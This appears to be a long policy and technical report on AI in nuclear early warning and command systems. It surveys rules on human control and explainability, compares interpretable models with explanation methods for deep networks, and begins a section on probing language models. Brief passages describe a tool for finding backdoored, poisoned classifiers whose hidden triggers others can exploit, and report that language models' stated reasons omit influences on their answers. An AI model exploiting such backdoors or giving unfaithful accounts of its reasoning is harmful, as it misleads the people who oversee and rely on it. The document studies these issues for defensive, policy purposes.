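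The Senate draft would also require the armed forces to keep records of "target selection data and logic" for autonomous weapons and military AI. If a system follows a written rule, that rule is the logic. For a deep network, engineers could store the input, the parameters and the score, and investigators could rerun the calculation exactly without anyone being able to state its logic in words. If the draft became law, someone would have to decide whether such a record meets the requirement. The job of testing these systems would go to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

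### Where the Pentagon asks for understanding

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles, which require all of the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with methods, data sources and design documents that people can inspect and audit. It has no exception for nuclear systems, so it covers AI in NC3 by implication.

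To make the infrared network traceable, its developers would record which launches, wildfires and gas flares they trained it on, who labelled them, and the test results. They would also teach officers where it performs well and where it performs badly. The principle would not require anyone to explain why the network gave a particular hot spot a score of 0.97, so it helps engineers and accident investigators more than the officer on watch.

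The U.S. Department of Defense uses stronger wording for weapons. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires "appropriate" technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This means that trained people must be able to explain the technology, not that the system must give its operator a reason for each output. The directive separately requires the operator's display to be readily understandable, and gives the example of a display that shows which actions the operator has to take and which ones the system will take. An operator could know all of that, and that every component is working, without knowing why the system picked a target.

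The directive probably does not apply to nuclear warning software, because it excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Hays mentions that the Air Force has designated NC3 as a weapon system, but the directive covers weapons that select or engage targets, and a program that raises an alert does neither.

The policy requires the least review where time is shortest. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and must repeat the review if the algorithms or the expected countermeasures change substantially. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from this review. The policy's wording on explanation still applies to those systems, but there is no senior review to enforce it.

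NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications are to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Allies kept the principle when they revised the strategy in 2024. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is more specific, requiring that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. This comes closer than the Pentagon's principle to what a watch officer needs, because it covers the output in front of her. The policy applies to British defence AI in general and does not single out nuclear command.

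### What changed in 2026

The Trump administration has been revising much of the American framework. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The wording of laws and directives therefore matters more, because vendors' own restrictions no longer provide a second limit.

The larger change came on 5 June, when the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and rescinds the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". A framework published alongside the Biden memorandum in October 2024 had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. That framework probably counts as associated guidance.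 If it does, the clearest public prohibition binding on the executive branch is no longer in effect. STRATCOM's statement has nearly the same wording but less force. The White House also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could restore the ban.

The new memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. Engineers could demonstrate both by testing a network, even if they could not interpret its internal workings. "Reliable" and "controllable" roughly match two of the 2020 principles, but none of the four terms matches "traceable", another of those principles. The memorandum also lists the four qualities as research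 priorities and does not mention interpretability.

The traceable principle seems to have survived. It is four years older than the rescinded memorandum, so it is hard to classify as guidance associated with that memorandum. In December 2025, Congress also relied on the ethical principles in Section 1533, which a president cannot repeal by memorandum. The Pentagon could still rewrite the principles, since the White House has told agencies to bring all relevant policies into line and review them every year.

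The White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to warn against a quick revision that might compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still discussed the existing definitions as the ones to update. No replacement appears to be public as of early October, so the directive's sentence on explanation stands for now.

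A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A new Pentagon instruction on software took effect in September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, and must have a person approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions. In this instruction, "traceability" means a good inventory, which is useful after a failure and easy to check.

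### Promises between governments

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly published a broader commitment in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly quotes both promises and goes further, demanding that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI.

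The three formulas have different consequences for a warning network, though a network that people cannot interpret could satisfy all of them. A fully automatic system that sent a president the message "attack confirmed" would be compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, as long as the president made any decision to use nuclear weapons. The French and British formula would require a person to be involved in producing the warning. The Assembly's formula would also require people to oversee the network itself, which might include deciding when to retrain it or switch it off.

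In the preamble, the Assembly raises concerns about hallucinations, automation bias and misleading results that could lead to accidental nuclear use. But the only transparency the Assembly asks for is between states, about risk reduction and disarmament. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they do so, "without prejudice to national security".

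The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its record. Despite the verb "demands", Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind member states. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. It also says the resolution created a forum for further talks.

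Russia and the United States both voted against the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. They also opposed a milder resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The American delegation said the milder text risked leading towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. As far as open sources show, Russia has made no public promise of human control comparable to the other four powers' statements.

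France's vote against the draft in committee is more surprising, because the resolution cites France's own promise with approval. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN debates, lists France among the eight opponents. The resolution's wider scope may explain the vote, since a state can pledge human involvement in decisions and still object to a demand about its entire command system. China and the United Kingdom also did not support the resolution, though they kept their earlier promises.

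Declarations on responsible military AI come closer to asking for interpretability, but fewer of the relevant states have endorsed them. The United States launched a political declaration in February 2023 that included human control over nuclear decisions, then dropped that sentence from the version that more than fifty states endorsed. The final text still asks for methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can inspect and audit. The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul calls both for human control over nuclear decisions and for personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace what military AI produces. China did not endorse it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and that China and the United States did not sign.

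The latest step came on 25 September 2026, when the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Trump and Xi, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and the next exchange is due by November. The channel might help both countries clear up a false alarm, but it does not commit either of them to any standard for the software that could cause one.

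| Text | Status, October 2026 | Exact demand | Whom it binds | Covers NC3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "traceable" principle (2020) | Apparently in force | "appropriate understanding" of technology, development and methods | Defense Department | By implication |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In force, with a rewrite ordered | Technologies and data "explainable by relevant personnel" | Defense Department | Weapon systems only; probably not warning software |
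| Section 1638 (2024) | Enacted as a statement of policy | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Nobody enforceably | Yes, without naming warning |
| STRATCOM posture statement (2025) | Stated policy | A human "in the loop" for critical actions | STRATCOM, by its own word | Yes |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force | "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" AI | National security agencies | By implication |
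| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Committee text | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Defense Department, if enacted | The launch decision |
| NATO principle (2021) | Kept in 2024 | Appropriately understandable and transparent AI | Allies, politically | Not by name |
| British defence policy (2022) | No known repeal | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs | UK defence ministry | By implication |
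| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Political promise | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Neither state legally | The decision only |
| UN resolution 80/23 (2025) | Adopted | "human control and oversight is maintained" | No state legally | Yes, all of it |
| Seoul Blueprint (2024) | Political declaration | Human control of nuclear decisions; personnel able to explain AI outputs | Endorsing states, politically | Nuclear decisions; explanation for military AI generally |

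### A proposal to require explanations

In *On the Precipice*, Hays recommends that the United States "build explainability and independent auditability" into NC3, so that commanders and civilian leaders understand why an AI system produces a given assessment. He suggests making the system's logic transparent and breaking it into sequential steps that people can easily follow. Auditors would run red-team exercises (in which specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses), stress tests and continuous verification. The obstacles he names are vendors' trade secrets and the military's practice of dividing secret information among people who may not share it. He also suggests letting users with security clearances flag and correct outputs, with a record of each version, much as Wikipedia's editors do.

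Hays concedes that AI systems get harder to explain as they become more capable, but he still calls systems without transparency or outside scrutiny "unacceptable risks in nuclear operations".

The proposal is sensible about audits but less clear about explanations. Its call for logic paths that people can follow would, if read strictly, exclude deep networks from NC3, including the sensor-fusion tools that Hays hopes will make warnings clearer. A looser reading would allow any network that comes with a plausible account of its output, even if that account doesn't reflect how the network produced it. Hays ranks uses by risk, with opaque models that drive launch-on-warning decisions at the top and predictive maintenance near the bottom, but he does not say whether the standard of explanation should vary with the risk. It probably should, because a wrong maintenance forecast about an antenna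 leaves time for someone to inspect it.

The official texts are also vague. They rely on words such as "appropriate", "relevant" and "understandable", so two contractors could build very different displays and both claim to comply. The Pentagon was aware of this in 2023, when Directive 3000.09 instructed its research chief and its chief AI officer to devise "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. This suggests that the department had not yet settled on any such requirements three years after adopting the principles.

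Loose wording is defensible because one standard has to cover both translation software and missile interceptors, and because a fixed measure can reward designers for satisfying it instead of helping the operator. But NC3 is narrow enough for a specific test. A tester could show officers a set of alarms, some from real launches and others from planted faults, and measure how often the system's explanation leads them to the right judgement within two minutes. None of the public texts requires a test of this kind.

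### Checking a rival's software

If nuclear-armed states agreed on such a standard, they would face a verification problem that arms control has largely avoided. Satellites can photograph silos and inspectors can count missiles, but neither can see what a warning computer calculates. A government could show inspectors a readable model and run a different one. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would prove that the inspectors saw the approved software, but not that the computers in the bunker were running it.

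Human control is just as hard to verify, because an outside observer can't tell a crew that examines each warning for three minutes from one that waits three minutes and presses the key without examining anything.

Inspection is also riskier when a model is easier to interpret. The hypothetical scorecard subtracts four points for a known gas flare, so a rival who read it would see that a missile launched from beside a flare scores only 3 of the 5 points needed for an alert. A deep network may have a similar weakness, but a rival would have to search its parameters to find it. Because the clarity that helps a country's own officers would also help an attacker, no state is likely to hand over its warning model for inspection.

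These difficulties are one reason for scepticism about the UN effort, which the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. A promise to keep the launch decision in human hands is still partly self-enforcing, because leaders would lose authority to a machine that could launch without them. A promise to use only interpretable models is less so, because a state would be tempted to break that promise if it believed an opaque network would detect attacks sooner, and nobody outside would know.

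States could instead disclose how their people check a warning. The United States did this when Hart and Goldwater's public report on the 1980 false alert described the crews' checks. The same warning system was still in service when the report appeared.

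## Readable models and explanations of deep networks

How well a person can follow a warning model depends mostly on its input. Engineers can often build an interpretable model if the input is a radar track, which is a short list of quantities such as altitude, speed and direction. They will probably need a deep network if the input is raw infrared video, along with a separate method to explain the network's output. These explanation methods help engineers find faults, but their test results are too mixed for an officer to rely on one when she doubts a single alarm. Governments do not publish the designs of their warning software, so most of this evidence comes from courts, hospitals and standard test datasets.

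### Models that a person can follow

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that software checks in order. A hypothetical one for radar tracks might read:

1. If the projected path never meets the ground, classify the object as a satellite or space launch.
2. Otherwise, if it is above 100 km and faster than 3 km/s, classify it as a ballistic missile.
3. Otherwise, classify it as an aircraft or something else.

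An officer could check the result against three items on her display. An engineer reading the list might also notice that a meteor satisfies rule 2. Meteors arrive at 11 km/s or more, faster than a ballistic missile, so the engineer could add an upper speed limit to the rule before any meteor caused an alarm.

A computer can learn such a list from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an algorithm called CORELS that learned three rules from Florida court records, using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. They predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. CORELS looks for the list *f* that minimises

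(share of training cases that *f* misclassifies) + λ × (number of rules in *f*).

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Each branch point in a decision tree is a question, and the answer determines the next question. A tree with three levels has at most eight endpoints, which an officer could learn. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024. She would still answer only ten questions for any one track, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

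An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

*y* = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a function that engineers can plot and inspect. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, such as brightness and burn time together. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a model of this type that predicts pneumonia deaths and has 56 components. It learned the same misleading asthma pattern as the neural network described earlier, but doctors could see the pattern in a graph and set that term to zero. The graphs also showed a sudden rise in risk at age 86 and a drop after 100, perhaps because doctors treat patients of those ages differently.

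Weld and Bansal also propose a useful test of understanding, which is whether a person can predict how changing one input would change a model's output. An officer who suspects that a radar is faulty needs to know how the output would change if the radar's reading were different.

The inputs for classifying tracks suit such models well. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, altitude, an angular rate and radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar. The output is a belief distribution, which can assign belief to a group of classes when the data do not separate them. One generous scoring criterion counts a whole trajectory as correct if more than ten of its samples are correct, and a sample counts as correct if the group with the highest belief includes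 the true class. An answer that names two classes can therefore pass, even if the officer needs to know which of the two is approaching.

### When the data are pixels

A patch of infrared video 64 pixels square and 50 frames long contains 204,800 numbers. A rule such as "if pixel 2,017 in frame 31 is brighter than 140" is easy to read but means nothing to an officer. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses the term "minimal interpretable unit" for the smallest thing a person can reason with. A trajectory becomes meaningful when it is drawn as a path on a map, and pixels become meaningful only when they form a recognisable shape.

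One compromise is a concept bottleneck. A deep network converts the image into a few named concepts, such as "plume present", "rising" and "near a known gas flare", and a scorecard or rule list then uses only those concepts. The officer can correct a concept she knows is wrong and see the new result. Engineers have to label many recordings with the concepts and choose concepts that will still matter when the threat changes.

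The second stage is readable, but the first is still a deep network. If all the training recordings of plumes came from silo fields, the network could report "plume present" because of the location, and the scorecard would pass on the mistake. Small changes to the input can also cause errors in the first stage. Weld and Bansal reproduce a well-known example in which an image recogniser's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" after researchers made a change to the image too small for people to see.

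### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should stop explaining opaque models and build interpretable ones instead. Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model's computation everywhere, it would itself be an interpretable model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

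Even if an explanation model matches a system's outputs, it may not show how the system produces them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, so the journalists' model could predict many of the same scores while calculating them differently.

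Rudin also objects that black boxes make it hard to include outside information. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. An officer who has just heard that a neighbouring state announced a space launch has the same problem, because she can't tell whether the score of 0.97 already accounts for the announcement. Clerical errors are also more likely with complicated models. With a 1% error rate on each of 130 entries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

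Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger rule with the burden of proof on the deployer and expects it to almost eliminate black boxes from such decisions. If the Pentagon applied that rule to NC3, a contractor would probably struggle to justify a deep network for radar tracks but might succeed for raw infrared video.

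Rudin's reply to one defense of secret models applies poorly to nuclear warning. The defense is that people would game a transparent model. Rudin answers that a good measure should improve the thing it measures, so that people who raise their credit scores become better borrowers. But a missile that evades a detector is just as dangerous as before, so states have a reason for secrecy that lenders lack. They could still use a readable model and restrict who may read it.

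### When readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did. She limits her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, and she acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She argues that even there, designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

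Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states precisely when requiring an interpretable model reduces accuracy. Of all the models that could do a task, let *A* be the set whose error is within a small margin ε of the best, and let *C* be the set of interpretable models. The requirement reduces accuracy by more than ε only if *A* and *C* have no member in common. Many different models can be almost equally accurate, so the sets may well overlap, but finding out requires trying to build an accurate interpretable model for the particular task.

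Recent results vary widely between tasks. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares models on 55 spreadsheet-style datasets. Three interpretable variants averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy, against 82.91% for a closely matched opaque model and 83.33% for the best opaque one. These variants predict by taking a weighted average of known cases. An analyst can see which past cases influenced a prediction but not why, because a deep network still determines how similar two cases are.

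The gap between readable models and black boxes is sometimes much larger. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with missed cases and false alarms, on seven datasets. On one, a simple decision tree scored 0.787 and the best black box 0.815. On another, the tree scored 0.448 and the black box 0.638. XNNTab, a neural network that its developers rewrote in terms of features people can describe, scored 0.634 on the second dataset but was well behind the best black box on a third, at 0.878 against 0.942.

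*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, which found a limited loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model. It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model to choose. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the type of task that missile warning involves. They didn't compare these methods with black boxes. An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree algorithm, which could matter if engineers have to retrain the model often.

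These averages are too coarse to answer the question for nuclear warning. A difference of 0.12 percentage points means 12 extra errors in 10,000 cases, and a warning system may need to make fewer errors than that in total. Some errors also matter more than others, so a less accurate model could be safer if it made its extra mistakes on wildfires that a second sensor would rule out. A fair test would compare models on missed launches and false alarms separately, using data from new boosters and degraded sensors.

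### Three ways to explain a network's score

Suppose engineers choose a deep network for the infrared video anyway, and it gives a hot spot a high score. Post-hoc methods assign each part of the input a share of responsibility for that score, but the methods define responsibility in different ways.

**Gradient saliency** measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If *S*(*x*) is the score for image *x*, the explanation is the set of slopes ∂*S*/∂*x*, one for each pixel, and software highlights the pixels with the largest slopes. This takes little computing, but it can miss the obvious cause. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a spot's brightness goes from 0 to 50, then stays at 1. At a brightness of 100 the slope is zero, so the spot gets no importance on the map even though it caused the alarm.

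A variant called integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline input *x̄*, such as a dark image, to the real one:

(*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα

In the example, the slope is 1/50 on the first half of the path and zero on the second half, so the average is 0.01. Multiplying by the change in brightness, 100, gives the spot a credit of 1, which is the whole score.

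**LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, treats the network as a sealed box and experiments on it. The software makes many altered copies of the image, each with different patches hidden, and records the network's score for each copy. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually linear, that imitates the network *f* on copies close to the original:

minimise Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

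Here *z* is an altered copy, π(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(*g*) penalises complicated models. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. LIME could reveal the location problem in the infrared network, because the score would fall when the software hid the silos but left the hot spot visible.

Hiding inputs one at a time can create situations that never occur. A radar target's speed, position and altitude depend on each other, so changing one alone may produce a physically impossible object, and the network's response to it reveals little about its response to real ones. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) addresses this problem in a system that divides a radar's time among targets. The paper adds a second neural network to LIME to preserve the relationships between inputs. This version matches the original system's decisions more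 closely than ordinary LIME does, but part of the explanation now comes from another network that people cannot read.

**Shapley values** come from a 1953 method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each input receives its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could join:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* of inputs that excludes *i*, *n* is the number of inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the network's score when it has only the inputs in *S*. Twenty inputs form over a million groups, so the popular software package SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of groups.

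Suppose a network has two inputs, plume brightness and trajectory. It gives a baseline score of 0.10 with neither input, 0.40 with plume brightness alone, 0.30 with trajectory alone and 0.90 with both.

| Order of joining | Added by brightness | Added by trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Trajectory first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
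| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The baseline and the credits add up to the score (0.10 + 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.90). An officer learns that both inputs raised the score, brightness somewhat more than the other. This is useful if one of the inputs should not have affected the score.

But she could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose she learns that the trajectory data are corrupt and subtracts 0.35 from 0.90, getting 0.55. That is above an alert threshold of, say, 0.50. The network's score without the trajectory is 0.40, so there should be no alert. The subtraction fails because 0.30 of the score depends on having both inputs, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. Displaying the four original scores would have prevented the error, but this is practical only with very few inputs.

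The credits also don't show whether the inputs were true. Brightness would get the same 0.45 whether the data came from a real plume, a stuck detector reporting a bright spot, or a simulated attack like the one in 1979.

Even the baseline is a choice, because removing brightness from an image means replacing it with something, such as black pixels, the local average or random noise. Each replacement can produce a different baseline score and therefore different credits.

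### Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Usually nobody knows the correct explanation of a deep network, so researchers test explanations for signs of failure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning.

The first test replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The maps from a method called guided backpropagation did not change, even after the whole network was random. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative credits became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture.

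In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, but for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. They compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any trained model. The officer looking at highlighted pixels in the outline of a flame could therefore find the picture convincing whatever the network had computed.

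These checks have their own limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified check that used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. If an image contains just one object, a good map and an outline may look the same. Passing a check is also weaker evidence than failing one, because a map can change with the parameters and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

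Another approach is to compare explanation methods with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to models for tabular data, text and images. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses about resolving such disagreements either gave a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the respondent did not know how to resolve them.

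Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different effects. In the earlier brightness example, the gradient of 0 correctly measured the effect of a slight change, and the integrated gradient of 1 correctly measured the effect of going from darkness to a bright spot. But an officer who sees only a highlighted picture cannot tell which effect it shows.

A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. In the Shapley example, removing brightness lowers the score by 0.60 and removing trajectory lowers it by 0.50, so the ranking passes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One way is to check whether the credits add up to the change in the score. Shapley values pass this check by construction, but so would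 an arbitrary split that gave one input 0.80 and the other zero.

The removal test also has the baseline problem. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of explanation methods is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. *NObSP* (2026) likewise concludes that no single metric is neutral between families of methods, and reports several metrics. A contractor could therefore choose a test that favours its own product, unless the buyer specifies the test beforehand.

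Tests of stability, which check whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, have a different flaw. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) that the usual versions largely ignore changes in the network's output. If a slight disturbance to the input changes the output from "launch" to "fire", a faithful explanation should change too, and a test that penalises this change is measuring the network's weakness.

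The most recent test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), examined 116 internal features of a language model and compared SHAP's estimates with the effects of deliberate changes inside the model. For the simpler of two prediction models, SHAP's estimates of how much a feature mattered had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects, and its estimates of whether the feature pushed the result up or down had a correlation of about zero. Infrared networks may behave differently, but an officer would first need to know which way each piece of evidence pushed the result, and SHAP could not show that here.

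### What DARPA's programme delivered

The largest military effort to solve these problems was the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that its goal was AI whose models and decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust. DARPA began by assuming that accuracy and explainability conflict, and illustrated this with a graph that Rudin criticises for having no data behind it and no units on its axes. Turek, a later programme manager, labels the same graph "notional" in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

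The slides also contain evidence against the assumption. Guided zoom, a technique that checks whether a network is using the same kind of evidence as it did in training, corrects some of the network's mistakes. It raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% in telling similar aircraft apart, which eliminated about one error in nine. Another team built a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, networks whose training data an attacker has altered so that a hidden trigger causes a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone. The team also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so a third party could exploit a weakness that someone else had planted. NC3 engineers could use such a tool before fielding a network, when they have weeks to investigate.

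About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but that the effort of interpreting them could reduce performance. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), from one of the teams, describes users who became better at predicting when their AI would fail.

DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but let them work on various problems of their own, so the results don't show which method is best. Turek's examples include bird photographs, chest scans and self-driving cars, but none involves missile warning. The programme did not produce an explanation method that suits every user.

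### Calibrated scores and warnings about unfamiliar data

An officer may get more help from knowing how often the network is right and whether the current case resembles those it was trained on. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 97% of hot spots scoring 0.97 turn out to be launches. A network's scores are not automatically calibrated, so engineers have to compare them with outcomes on fresh data and adjust them.

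Calibration can fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose half the hot spots in the training data were launches, and the network's scores were well calibrated on those data. A score of 0.97 then corresponds to odds of 97 to 3 in favour of a launch. In service, perhaps only 1 hot spot in 1,000 is a launch. If launches and other hot spots each look the same as before, the correct odds are (97/3) × (1/999), and the probability of a launch is about 3%. The display would still show 0.97 unless engineers had corrected for the change.

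They could make this correction for launches, which are common, but not for attacks, because there is no record of attacks to compare with the scores. Fazelpour notes that methods for estimating uncertainty have a firmer theoretical basis for linear and logistic models than for deep learning, partly because the simpler models make stronger assumptions about how the data arise. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimates can be wrong too.

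An out-of-distribution warning tells the officer that an input differs from the training data. The simplest version measures the distance from the average in standard deviations:

*D* = |*x* − μ| / σ

If boosters in the training data burned for 180 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20, a new booster that burns for 100 seconds is four standard deviations from the average, so its *D* is 4. Engineers can extend the formula to many quantities at once, including the values inside a deep network. The message "burn time unlike any booster in training" gives the officer a clear reason to discount the network's score and rely on the radar.

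If the threshold flags 1% of ordinary inputs and the system examines 1,000 hot spots a day, officers will receive ten needless warnings daily and may start to ignore them. The check also detects only unfamiliar data, which are not always false. The moon's echo in 1960 might have triggered it, but the simulated attack of 1979 probably would not have, because it was realistic. A decoy that closely imitates a known missile would also pass.

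A large nuclear attack would be unlike anything in the recorded data, so a sensitive check for unfamiliar inputs would probably also give its warning during a real attack. The officer could not assume that the warning meant a false alarm.

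## What can be seen inside large language models

Researchers can identify some of the concepts active inside a large language model and trace parts of its computation, but they cannot yet fully explain why it produced a particular paragraph. A large language model is a deep network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can also generate reasons for its answer, which an officer can read without special tools, but experiments have repeatedly found that these reasons leave out things that affected the answer.

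Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. However, armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, argues for using AI throughout NC3, but his examples are early warning and detection. A language model would more likely summarise intelligence, draft options or operate planning software.

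Suppose a model condenses forty overnight intelligence reports for a planning staff. According to the summary, a rival's missile brigade has left its garrison and is probably preparing to fire. One of the reports mentions a scheduled exercise for that brigade. The planners need to know whether that report affected the summary, because the summary will affect which options they prepare. Saliency maps or Shapley values could rank the words in the reports by influence, but they wouldn't show what the model had inferred from those words.

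### Reading concepts from internal activity

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A **probe** is a small formula that estimates from these numbers whether a concept is present:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

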